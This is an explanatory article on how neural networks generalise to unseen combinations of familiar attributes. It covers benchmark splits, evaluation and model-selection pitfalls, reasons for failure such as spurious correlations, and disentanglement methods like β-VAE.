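# Generalising a neural network to unseen combinations of attributes: disentanglement, data collection and data augmentation compared

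## What is an unseen combination, and how is success on it measured?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output on examples with the correct answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The examples differ in properties such as the shape and colour of an object, the speaker and microphone of a recording, or the diagnosis and hospital behind an X-ray. Each such property is called an attribute, and each setting of it, such as "red" for colour, is called a value. Some researchers call attributes factors or concepts.

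Training data rarely contain every pairing of attribute values. One hospital may send mostly cancer cases and another mostly routine screenings, or a radio laboratory may have recorded each transmitter on a single channel. Compositional generalisation is the ability to answer correctly on pairings missing from the training data when each value is familiar. Networks that make almost no errors on familiar pairings often do badly on unseen ones, and how badly depends a great deal on which pairings the experimenter removes and how the experimenter measures performance.

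### A grid with holes

For example, a network's task might be to name the shape in images that vary in shape and colour. The table shows the number of training images for each combination of shape and colour.

| | red | green | blue | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ellipse | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| heart | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| square | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Blue hearts are a rare combination, with only ten images, but a training procedure can make those images count for more. Blue squares are an unseen combination because the data contain many blue images and many squares but no blue squares. Yellow is an unseen value because the data contain no yellow images. Coverage is the share of possible combinations that appear in the training data, which here is eight of the nine pairings of familiar values.

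When a correlation between attributes changes at test time, the distribution of images over the whole grid of combinations changes. Suppose nearly all ellipses in training were blue, nearly all hearts red and nearly all squares green, while the test images mixed shapes and colours evenly. Colour would then predict shape in training but not at test, which makes it a shortcut. If there were no exceptions in training, six of the nine combinations would be missing from it, and the test set would contain unseen combinations.

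Published taxonomies classify distribution shifts differently. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes spurious correlation, low-data drift (some values are scarce) and unseen data shift (some values are absent). In *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the check for attribute generalization flags any group that occurs in the test set but not in training, so it doesn't separate unseen combinations of known values from unseen values. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest definition of an unseen combination. It requires that images with given attributes look the same in training and at test, and that the test set contains new combinations but no new values.

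Ordinary supervised training has no special treatment for any cell. It minimises the average error over the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the network and $\mathcal L$ a penalty for wrong answers. Ten blue hearts contribute ten terms to a sum of 7,010, and blue squares contribute none. On the way to its answer the network computes a representation, an internal vector of numbers that a final layer turns into a prediction, and nothing in the formula says how that vector should treat a blue square. Seen accuracy is the share of correct answers on new images from the filled cells. Unseen accuracy is the same share on images from the empty one.

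A classifier does much worse on a combination that is absent from its training data than on one that is rare. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, shows waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, and the smallest of its four groups has 56 of the 4,795 training images by Yang and colleagues' count. Mahajan and colleagues compared the standard dataset with versions missing one group entirely. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst, fell from 62.3% to 43.0%. GroupDRO, a method that concentrates training on the group with the highest error, fell from 87.3% to 42.3%, losing its whole advantage over ordinary training. The figures for the reduced datasets are averaged over the choice of deleted group, and some deletions removed a common group, so they somewhat overstate the drop from losing only the rarest one. Average accuracy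 largely hides the problem, since ordinary training still scored 77.9% overall with a group missing.

### A fixed process and shifting proportions

Why should anyone expect a network to succeed on the empty cell at all? The usual justification is an assumption about where images come from. Wiles and colleagues write the joint distribution of an image $x$ and its $K$ attributes $y^{1:K}$ as a product:

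$$p(y^{1:K},x)=p(y^{1:K})\;p(x\mid y^{1:K}).$$

The factor $p(y^{1:K})$ gives the proportion of each combination, and $p(x\mid y^{1:K})$ is the process that turns a combination into an image. The assumption is that only the proportions differ between training and test, while the process stays the same. For example, blue squares look the same in training and test, but their proportion in the training set is zero.

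Three remedies follow from this factorisation, and Wiles and colleagues went on to train more than 85,000 models to compare methods of each kind.

- Reweight or collect: give each training example the weight $p(y^{1:K})/p_{\text{train}}(y^{1:K})$, so that the proportions match the desired ones, and gather new examples where there is nothing to weight.
- Synthesise: learn an approximation of the process $p(x\mid y^{1:K})$ and use it to make images of the missing combinations.
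- Learn a representation: recover from the image the underlying factors that produced it, so that a small classifier on top need not depend on the proportions in the training data.

To make the nine seen pairings in the grid equally common, each blue heart needs a weight of about 78 and each image in a full cell about 0.78. Blue squares have $p_{\text{train}}=0$, so no weighting can make up for their absence. Synthesis has a related difficulty, because the generator must produce a blue square without having learned from one. Even if the process that produces the images is fixed, that doesn't determine what it does in an empty cell. In *Relational Structural Causal Models*, Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) proved that, for scenes made up of varying objects, data on seen combinations cannot determine unseen ones without further assumptions.

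### How far the test items lie from the training data

With two attributes, an unseen combination is a pair of values that is missing from the training data. *Decomposed Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2026) describes a benchmark of aerial building images that keeps four pairings for training (hipped roofs on residential buildings, gable roofs on commercial ones, flat roofs on industrial ones, and "other" roofs on public ones) and tests on all the rest. With three or more attributes, there are degrees of being unseen. A small blue cube may be new only as a triple, with small cubes, blue cubes and small blue balls all present in training, or those pairs may be missing too.

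In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) measured this difference with the compositional similarity index $c$. They match each test item to the training item that shares the most attribute values with it. The index is the number of values that the hardest test items share with their matches. If a network must predict $I$ attributes, $c$ ranges from 0 to $I$.

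They build what they call an orthotopic split, named after the box-shaped regions it cuts out of the grid, by reserving some values of every attribute. An image stays in the training set only if at most $c$ of its attributes take reserved values, and every other image goes to the test set. Suppose the reserved values are "small", "blue" and "cube". At $c=2$, only small blue cubes are removed from training. At $c=1$, all small cubes, all blue cubes and all small blue objects are removed, so the training images closest to a small blue cube, such as a large red cube, share only one value with it. At $c=0$, no reserved value appears in training, which is the unseen-value case, or extrapolation. At $c=I$, nothing is removed, and the test is on familiar combinations.

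A high score at $c=2$ is weak evidence that a network has learned a disentangled representation, meaning one in which each attribute has its own part that does not change when the other attributes do. At $c=2$, a network that stores "small cube" as a single unit can still answer correctly about a small blue cube, because the pair occurred in training. At $c=1$, that unit is useless.

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six image datasets, using roughly 60% of the images for training at every value of $c$. The table shows their results for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. An answer counts as correct only if the network gets every attribute right.

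| Dataset | Attributes | Seen accuracy (%), split with c=1 | Test, c=0 | c=1 | c=2 | c=3 | c=4 | c=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 3 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 51.0 | | | |
| I-RAVEN (puzzle shapes) | 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 17.5 | | | |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 86.7 | 97.9 | | |
| CLEVR (rendered solids) | 4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 45.5 | 71.7 | | |
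| Shapes3D (solids in a room) | 5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 85.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | |
| MPI3D (photographs of objects on a robot arm) | 6 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 41.6 | 55.6 | 95.0 | 65.5 | 96.0 |

Accuracy mostly rises with $c$, but even at $c=1$ no design matched its own accuracy on seen combinations on any of the six datasets, not even one with a separate sub-network for each attribute. The zeros at $c=0$ are partly due to the scoring, because a classifier trained without yellow examples has not learned to output "yellow", and one wrong attribute makes the whole answer count as wrong.

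Nearly every architecture in the study breaks the pattern on MPI3D at $c=4$, which suggests that the cause lies in the split more than in the networks. One possible explanation is that the splits differ in more than $c$. To keep the training share steady, the researchers had to reserve more values as $c$ rose. On MPI3D, they reserved 18 of the 40 settings of each position axis at $c=3$ and 30 of 40 at $c=4$. Accuracy still rose with $c$ when 10% of the MPI3D training images had random label errors and two attributes were left unlabelled. Under these conditions, a ResNet-50 scored 0%, 38.1%, 57.8% and 75.2% as $c$ went from 0 to 3.

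*Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025) similarly reports that models predict attributes less well as the object categories in the test set become less related in meaning to those in the training set.

Earlier studies used the phrase "compositional generalisation" for tests at opposite ends of this range, some at $c=1$ and some at $c=I-1$, so their headline results are not directly comparable. Scores also depend on the number of attributes held out. An older protocol excludes combinations of only two attributes at a time and needs a new training run for every pair. On the same kinds of network, orthotopic scores were 11.6 points lower on average than pairwise scores, partly because the orthotopic split removes 40% of the data and the pairwise split removes 10%. Averages over pairs can also hide failure on a particular pair. When the held-out pair on dSprites was shape and size, most networks scored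 100% on seen combinations and exactly 0% on unseen ones.

### Keeping score

Success is harder to measure on collections of real photographs, because the network must choose among thousands of labels and tends to favour those it trained on. C-GQA, a benchmark that labels photographs with an object and its state, has 5,592 seen combinations and a test set with 923 unseen ones. The usual protocol, as *WARM-CAT* (2026) describes it, adds a constant bias to the scores of all unseen labels and varies it from minus to plus infinity. Each value of the bias gives a seen accuracy $S$ and an unseen accuracy $U$, which form one point on a curve. Researchers report the area under that curve (AUC) and the best harmonic mean, $2SU/(S+U)$. The harmonic mean is low when either accuracy is low, so accuracies of 90% and 10% give only 18%.

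The "best unseen accuracy" in such tables is more generous than it sounds because it is measured with the bias at plus infinity, which rules out every seen label. The network still has to pick the right unseen label, and *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) points out that 922 wrong ones remain on C-GQA. The method in that paper reaches a harmonic mean of 35.4 and an AUC of 17.3 on this dataset. Its AUC drops to 4.4 in the open-world version of the test, where the candidates are not limited to a list of pairings known to occur.

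Measured success also depends on which model is reported, because training produces many candidates with different settings and stopping points. Picking the candidate that scores best on the test set, known as oracle selection, uses information that nobody has in practice. When Camposampiero and colleagues instead selected models using held-out images of seen combinations, the chosen models scored 9.26 points below the oracle's on average. Selecting on one held-out combination left them 9.97 points below. Yang and colleagues compared selection methods by worst-group accuracy on six datasets. Models selected by overall accuracy scored 15.0 points below the oracle's choice, while those selected by accuracy on the worst class scored only 1.8 points below.

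A gap of that size can be as large as the gains that a new method reports. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with the label, most of the improvement from specialised methods disappeared when researchers stopped using the test setting for selection, according to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021). The observation comes from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which asks researchers to label oracle results as such and not to compare them with baselines tuned without an oracle. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) suggests using several test domains (settings that data come from, such as hospitals) to reduce how much test information leaks into selection.

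Results may not be comparable even when the dataset and method are the same. On Waterbirds with no group deleted, Mahajan and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 87.3% for GroupDRO, while Yang and colleagues report 73.1%. For the lower figure, GroupDRO had no background labels in training or model selection, so it could balance only the two classes of bird.

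## Why does a network fail on a new combination of familiar attributes?

Deleting one combination from the training data can ruin a classifier that otherwise works. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" appear mostly in contradictions. Mahajan and colleagues deleted the pairings of label and negation one at a time, as they had done with the groups in Waterbirds. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy averaged 7.5%, compared with 68.0% when every pairing was present and about 33% for random guessing.

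A score that far below chance means the classifier learned something from the other pairings that is wrong for the missing one. This can happen in three main ways. The seen combinations may not determine the right answer, noise may make the correlation between attributes useful for prediction, or the final layer may predict an attribute incorrectly even though the representation contains it.

### Three filled cells do not fix the fourth

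Suppose a network must output a number for each image of a circle or square in red or blue. In training, the correct output is 0 for red circles and 1 for blue circles and red squares, and there are no blue squares. At least three simple rules fit these data perfectly.

| Rule | Red circle | Blue circle | Red square | Blue square (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point for blue, one point for square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
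| 1 if the object is blue, square or both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if the object is blue or square, but not both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A million more images of the seen pairings would not help to choose between them. In the last rule the attributes interact, because blue raises the output for circles and lowers it for squares. For any rule at all, the missing value is

$$f(\text{blue square})=f(\text{blue circle})+f(\text{red square})-f(\text{red circle})+\gamma,$$

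where $\gamma$ measures the interaction. Only blue squares carry information about $\gamma$, so no method can infer it from the other three cells. Medicine has the same problem with drugs that are safe separately and harmful together, since records of patients who took only one of them don't reveal the danger.

To fill the empty cell, one has to assume that each attribute acts in the same way in every combination, which here means $\gamma=0$. Mahajan and colleagues state this assumption for the process that produces the images. They suppose that the probability of an image $x$ with attribute values $z_1,\dots,z_m$ is proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i E_i(x,z_i))$, with a separate "energy" term for each attribute. If waterbirds on land are missing from Waterbirds, it follows that

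$$p(x\mid\text{waterbird, land})\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid\text{waterbird, water})\;p(x\mid\text{landbird, land})}{p(x\mid\text{landbird, water})}.$$

In their toy example, each "image" is a point in the plane, and the four groups are round clouds of points centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). If the last group is missing from the training data, multiplying the densities of the second and third clouds and dividing by that of the first gives a round cloud centred exactly at (−1, −1). But if the missing cloud had been at (3, 3), the training data would have been identical and the formula would still have given (−1, −1).

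Even with the assumption, some empty cells cannot be inferred. In the grid of shapes and colours in the previous section, blue squares can be written as red squares plus blue ellipses minus red ellipses. If every ellipse were blue, every heart red and every square green, no such sum would give any other pairing. Mahajan and colleagues proved that only the combinations given by sums of this kind can be inferred. This set grows quickly as more combinations are observed. For $m$ attributes with $d$ values each, where $d$ is large, $2c(md+d\log d)$ combinations drawn at random are enough to infer all $d^m$ with probability above $1-1/c$. Five attributes with 100 values each have ten billion combinations, and about 19,000 random ones are enough with 90% probability.

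Real data seem to satisfy the assumption well enough for it to be useful. Mahajan and colleagues built it into a classifier, which reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.7% on MultiNLI with a pairing missing, compared with 7.5% for ordinary training. On Waterbirds with a group missing, it reached 78.7%, compared with 43.0%. Their classifier also used labels for the second attribute, which ordinary training did not.

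Other formal results make the assumption in a more general form. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, studied networks that receive the attributes and must draw the image. They assume that the true process has the form

$$f(z)=C\big(\varphi_1(z_1),\dots,\varphi_K(z_K)\big),$$

where each $\varphi_k$ produces one component, such as a coloured shape, and $C$ puts the components together, for example by placing one shape in front of another. A network that fits the training data perfectly will also be right on every new combination if, besides some technical conditions on smoothness and a starting point, the following hold:

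- The network puts its components together with the same function $C$ as the true process.
- Every value of every component occurs somewhere in training.
- The training combinations vary enough to reveal each component fully. A shape that always sits behind another one in the same place never shows some of its pixels.

Most of the restriction comes from the condition on $C$. Without it, any function can be written in this form by letting $C$ be the whole function and each $\varphi_k$ be the identity, so calling a process "compositional" rules nothing out by itself.

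In their experiment, the images showed two shapes, and in training one shape kept a basic configuration while the other varied freely. A network without built-in structure scored 0.948 on the training combinations but −0.500 over all combinations, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always drawing the average image. A network with the right $C$ scored 0.951 over all combinations. The unstructured network had enough capacity for the task, because it scored 0.931 when its training images covered the whole range. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a version of the structured network that violated the third condition still scored 0.979.

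Interactions between attributes are less of an obstacle when the network's structure matches them. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, considers the task of computing $(x_1\oplus x_2)\oplus x_3$ from three bits, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Training includes every input except 100 and 110, so $x_1=1$ never occurs with $x_3=0$. But all four pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ occur, and so do all four pairs of $x_1\oplus x_2$ and $x_3$, so in a network that computes the two steps separately, neither step receives a new input pair at test time.

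Li gave a computer-checked proof that a model provably generalises in this sense if and only if it meets three requirements. Its steps must match those of the task, each intermediate value in the network must correspond to only one true intermediate value, and the network must use no more distinct intermediate values than the task has. A network that met all three got every unseen input right in 25 runs. An ordinary network and networks that violated any one requirement got every unseen input wrong. The "only if" half of the theorem assumes that a provably generalising model has already encountered in training every input its components will receive.

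Training systematically favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) derives which function results for kernel models, in which only a final linear layer learns and the representation below it stays fixed. The paper assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many attribute values they share. On a pair of attribute values $(z_1,z_2)$ seen in training, the model's output is $f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2)$, which can fit any training data. On an unseen pair, the last term vanishes and only the sum of the first two remains. Such a model therefore cannot get the "blue or square, but not both" rule right on the unseen pair.

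It can also get the additive rule wrong. Training spreads the work over all available terms, so the model stores part of each answer in $f_{12}$, which is useless on new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In their addition task, the output on unseen pairs is the true sum multiplied by

$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S},$$

where $p$ is the number of values that training pairs with everything, and $S$, at most ½, is the weight of each single attribute in the representation. With $S=0.4$ and $p=1$, $m$ is two thirds, so a true sum of 6 comes out as 4. With $p=3$ it comes out as about 5.1. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on pairs of images gave similarly compressed answers, and the compression eased as the training set covered more rows and columns.

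The same study also produced a shortcut in a task where a context attribute determined which of two other attributes decided the answer. When the researchers removed so many combinations from the training data that the context alone predicted two thirds of the remaining answers, all three kinds of network scored below chance on the removed combinations. They scored above chance when fewer combinations were removed.

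### Noise makes the correlation worth using

A network can rely on a correlation even when the training data contain every combination. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, show why with a problem small enough to solve by hand. Two attributes $s_1$ and $s_2$ are numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 in training. The model receives a noisy measurement of each, $x_i=s_i+n_i$, with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and must estimate both attributes. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is

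$$\hat s=Mx,\qquad M=C_s\,(C_s+\sigma^2 I)^{-1},\qquad C_s=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $\sigma^2=0.1$ this gives

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.81&0.14\\0.14&0.81\end{pmatrix}.$$

The estimate of $s_1$ thus gives some weight to $x_2$, which measures a different attribute. This helps in training, because $x_1$ is noisy and $x_2$ provides indirect evidence about $s_1$.

The error arises because the best estimate shrinks the measured difference between the attributes more than their measured sum. In training, the sum $s_1+s_2$ has variance 3.6 and its noise has variance 0.2, so the best estimate is 3.6/3.8, or 95%, of the measured sum. The difference has variance 0.4 and the same noise variance, so the best estimate is only 0.4/0.6, or 67%, of the measured difference. Measurements of (1, 1), a common kind of pair, therefore give estimates of 0.95 and 0.95, while measurements of (1,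 −1), a rare kind, give 0.67 and −0.67.

At test time, the explained variance changes linearly with the new correlation $r$, as approximately $0.876+0.054\,r$. It is 91.9% at the training correlation of 0.8, 87.6% at zero and 83.3% at −0.8. Funke and colleagues state a noise variance of 0.01, but their matrix and the first two percentages above, which they also report, follow from 0.1. With 0.01, this drop nearly vanishes (second row of the table).

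| Training correlation | Noise variance | Weight on own measurement | Weight on the other | Explained at training correlation (%) | At 0 (%) | At −0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 91.9 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 95.2 | 45.4 | 5.4 |

In the last row, the attributes always agree in the training data, so unequal pairs are unseen combinations. The model averages the two measurements, which works very well in training but very poorly on unequal pairs. If the noise were also zero, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would be equal in every training example, and any two weights that sum to one would fit perfectly. The training data would then not determine the weights, as in the undetermined grid.

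More training data would not fix the failure in the first row, because those weights are already the best possible ones for the training distribution. A model that used only each attribute's own measurement would explain 90.9% at every correlation. Ordinary training does not produce that model, because other weights explain one percentage point more on the training distribution. Recovering it requires adding a suitable penalty.

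Funke and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They placed two handwritten digits side by side, each a 3 or an 8, and made matching pairs more common in training. Networks trained in the ordinary way lost accuracy when this correlation changed, but the drop was clear only when grey patches covered parts of the digits, because clean digits contain too little noise.

A network can fail on rare combinations in photographs of faces even without added noise. Funke and colleagues trained a small network on celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset, chosen so that being male and smiling had a correlation of 0.8. On new faces with the same correlation, the network made errors on 4% of non-smiling women and 5% of smiling men, the two common combinations, but on 33% of smiling women and 49% of non-smiling men. The training set included both rare combinations, so their absence can't explain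 these errors.

### The attribute may be there, and the final layer may misread it

A network may mistake a waterbird in a forest for a landbird because its representation holds no usable information about the bird, or because its final layer gives too much weight to the trees even though the representation describes the bird well. The first problem calls for changes to the body of the network or to its training data, while the second needs only a new final layer, which takes little compute to train.

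Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used the Waterbirds dataset to distinguish between the two possibilities in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks on versions of the dataset in which bird and background were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on ordinary images and on images of the birds on a plain grey background.

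| Share of training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images (%) | Worst-group accuracy, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The bottom row is a test on unseen combinations, because the training set contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. The network recognised the birds nearly as well as the one trained on balanced data when the images had no background. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image was close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, so a strong background score could outweigh the bird's. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which may account for much of their ability to recognise birds.

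To correct this error, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new final layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group, keeping the rest of the network fixed. This raised worst-group accuracy on the standard dataset from 74.9% to 92.9%. The method needs examples of the combinations the network gets wrong. If a combination is unseen, the earlier layers may contain all the necessary information, but the training data don't determine how the final layer should weigh it.

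A network's features can also lack information about an attribute. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit (0 or 1) on top and a harder picture below, where both halves predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied on the digit and got 0% on the worst group when the halves disagreed. When the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a new final layer trained on balanced examples could identify it with high accuracy. When it showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise, accuracy was poor. With a correlation of 99% instead of 100%, the new layer identified the cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on them alone.

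Information missing from a network's last representation may still be present in earlier layers. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear classifiers on each layer of fixed networks. On CelebA, the best earlier layer beat the last representation by 20 points. They trained these classifiers only on the original, correlated data, but used examples from the shifted data to choose the layer. When they also trained the classifiers on shifted examples, earlier layers gained 16.8 points on Colored MNIST for residual networks but only 1.1 points for vision transformers, so how much information the late layers lose depends on the architecture.

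Retraining the final layer does not always remove the shortcut either. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst group but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

Researchers usually check whether a representation contains an attribute by training a linear classifier, or probe, to predict it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can be accurate even on a random, untrained network if the network has enough features. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available, but not that the attribute has its own stable direction in the representation or that the probe will work on new combinations.

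*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) found that readouts can fail to transfer in models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Probes for the state of the robot's hand did well on familiar data but much worse on a shifted version of the tasks. New probes trained on the shifted data recovered part of the loss. In 96.6% of comparisons, the original probe did worse on the shifted data than it had on familiar data, and worse than the new probe. Much of the information had survived the shift, but the models encoded it differently. The part that the new probes could not recover may have been lost.

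The most direct way to test generalisation to unseen combinations is to train the classifier on some combinations and test it on the others. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) did this with fixed representations from several large pretrained models. It found that they all beat a residual network trained from scratch, and that all of them still improved when the classifier's training data covered more combinations.

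## How can training force a network to separate correlated attributes?

An extra term in the training objective can push a network towards a disentangled representation, with one part for shape and another for colour, for example. These objectives differ mainly in how much labelling they need. Some use only the images, some also use a few labels or pairs of related images, and some need a label for every attribute. Correlated attributes cause problems for all three kinds, including a popular penalty that uses full labels.

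### Learning from images alone

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks that learn to compress images and rebuild them. For each image $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$ for every dimension $j$ of a short vector $z$, often with about ten dimensions. The decoder receives a random draw from these distributions and tries to redraw the image. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added a single adjustable number, $\beta$, to the objective that training maximises:

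$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is high when the decoder can redraw the image from $z$. In the second term, $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution for this image, and $p(z)$ is a fixed reference distribution, the prior, in which all dimensions are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. For one dimension it equals $\tfrac12(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2)$, which is zero only if $\mu_j=0$ and $\sigma_j=1$. A dimension with those values for every image carries no information, so the second term penalises storing information in $z$, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

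An ordinary VAE has $\beta=1$. Higgins and colleagues used 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for the CelebA portraits, where separate latent dimensions controlled head angle, expression and hair style. A high $\beta$ also removes fine detail from the reconstructed images. The quality of the fit therefore can't guide the choice of $\beta$, and the researchers chose it using a few labels or by looking at the results.

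Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, worked out which part of the charge does the separating. Averaged over the $N$ training images, with $n$ as the index of an image, the divergence splits into three terms:

$$\underbrace{I_q(z;n)}_{\text{information about the image}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}}+\underbrace{\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{fit of each dimension to the prior}}.$$

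Total correlation is zero only when the latent dimensions are statistically independent across the dataset. A β-VAE penalises all three terms of the KL divergence more heavily, so it also discourages the encoder from storing useful information. Chen and colleagues increased the penalty on total correlation alone and got better separation for the same quality of fit.

Independence is not the same as separation, however. Suppose size and brightness vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution. Their scaled sum and difference,

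$$u=\frac{\text{size}+\text{brightness}}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{\text{size}-\text{brightness}}{\sqrt2},$$

are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that receives $u$ and $v$ can undo the mixing internally and draw exactly the same images, so an objective that depends only on the images and on independence gives both codes the same score. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that such mixed codes exist for any independent attributes with a probability density, not just normal ones, and that there are infinitely many of them. Learning disentangled representations from images alone is therefore impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

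The theorem leaves open whether the usual networks happen to favour the right code. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. Separation depended more on the seed and the penalty strength than on the method. The researchers found no way to identify the well-separated models without labels.

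### What happens when the attributes are correlated

In Locatello's setting, a code that separates the attributes is one of many equally good codes. When the attributes are correlated, it is worse than the others. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of foot length and body height. If both are standardised and normally distributed, their sum and difference, each divided by its standard deviation, are independent standard normal variables, as the prior requires. A code with one dimension for foot length and one for height doesn't match the prior, because its dimensions are correlated. The paper proves that when the prior's dimensions are independent and the attributes are not, a model can fit the data perfectly only if its representation mixes the attributes.

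They then trained 2,880 models with the same six methods on images in which two attributes were correlated. The training images came from a band around a straight line in the grid of value pairs, and the band's width, $\sigma$, set the strength of the correlation. The scores in the table measure how hard it is to tell the two attributes apart in the representation, and higher scores mean more mixing.

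| Dataset and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 (strong) | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two joint positions of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data typically mixed object size and angle across two dimensions. One dimension followed the line along which they changed together, and the other covered small deviations from it. This mixing was much weaker on the other two datasets. The Shapes3D model with the best overall separation score mixed only this pair, and it could still redraw images with a large object and a small angle, a pairing with zero probability in its training data.

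A few labelled images are enough to remove much of the mixing after training. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two shared dimensions to the true attributes, then replaced those dimensions with its predictions. The Shapes3D score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images, and only to 0.15 with 10,000. This linear correction fails when the mixing spreads over more than two dimensions, or when an attribute such as colour has no natural order.

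Pairs of images can replace the labels. The two images in each pair differ in one attribute, but the network isn't told which one. Training estimates which dimensions the images share and forces those to be equal, which rules out most codes that mix attributes. Models trained this way often separated the attributes perfectly, even at the strongest correlation. Neighbouring video frames could provide such pairs because little changes between them, but photographs collected one at a time could not.

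More recent unsupervised work replaces independence with other assumptions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) gives the example of an object's position on a field, which a model can describe by x and y coordinates or by a distance and an angle. If positions are spread evenly over the field, assuming independence favours the x and y coordinates. Without that assumption, both descriptions explain the images equally well, so choosing between them requires another condition. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines attributes by how each one acts on the image instead of by their statistics. Its theory allows correlation but assumes that every attribute can vary freely around any point in the data, so it doesn't cover attributes that always vary together.

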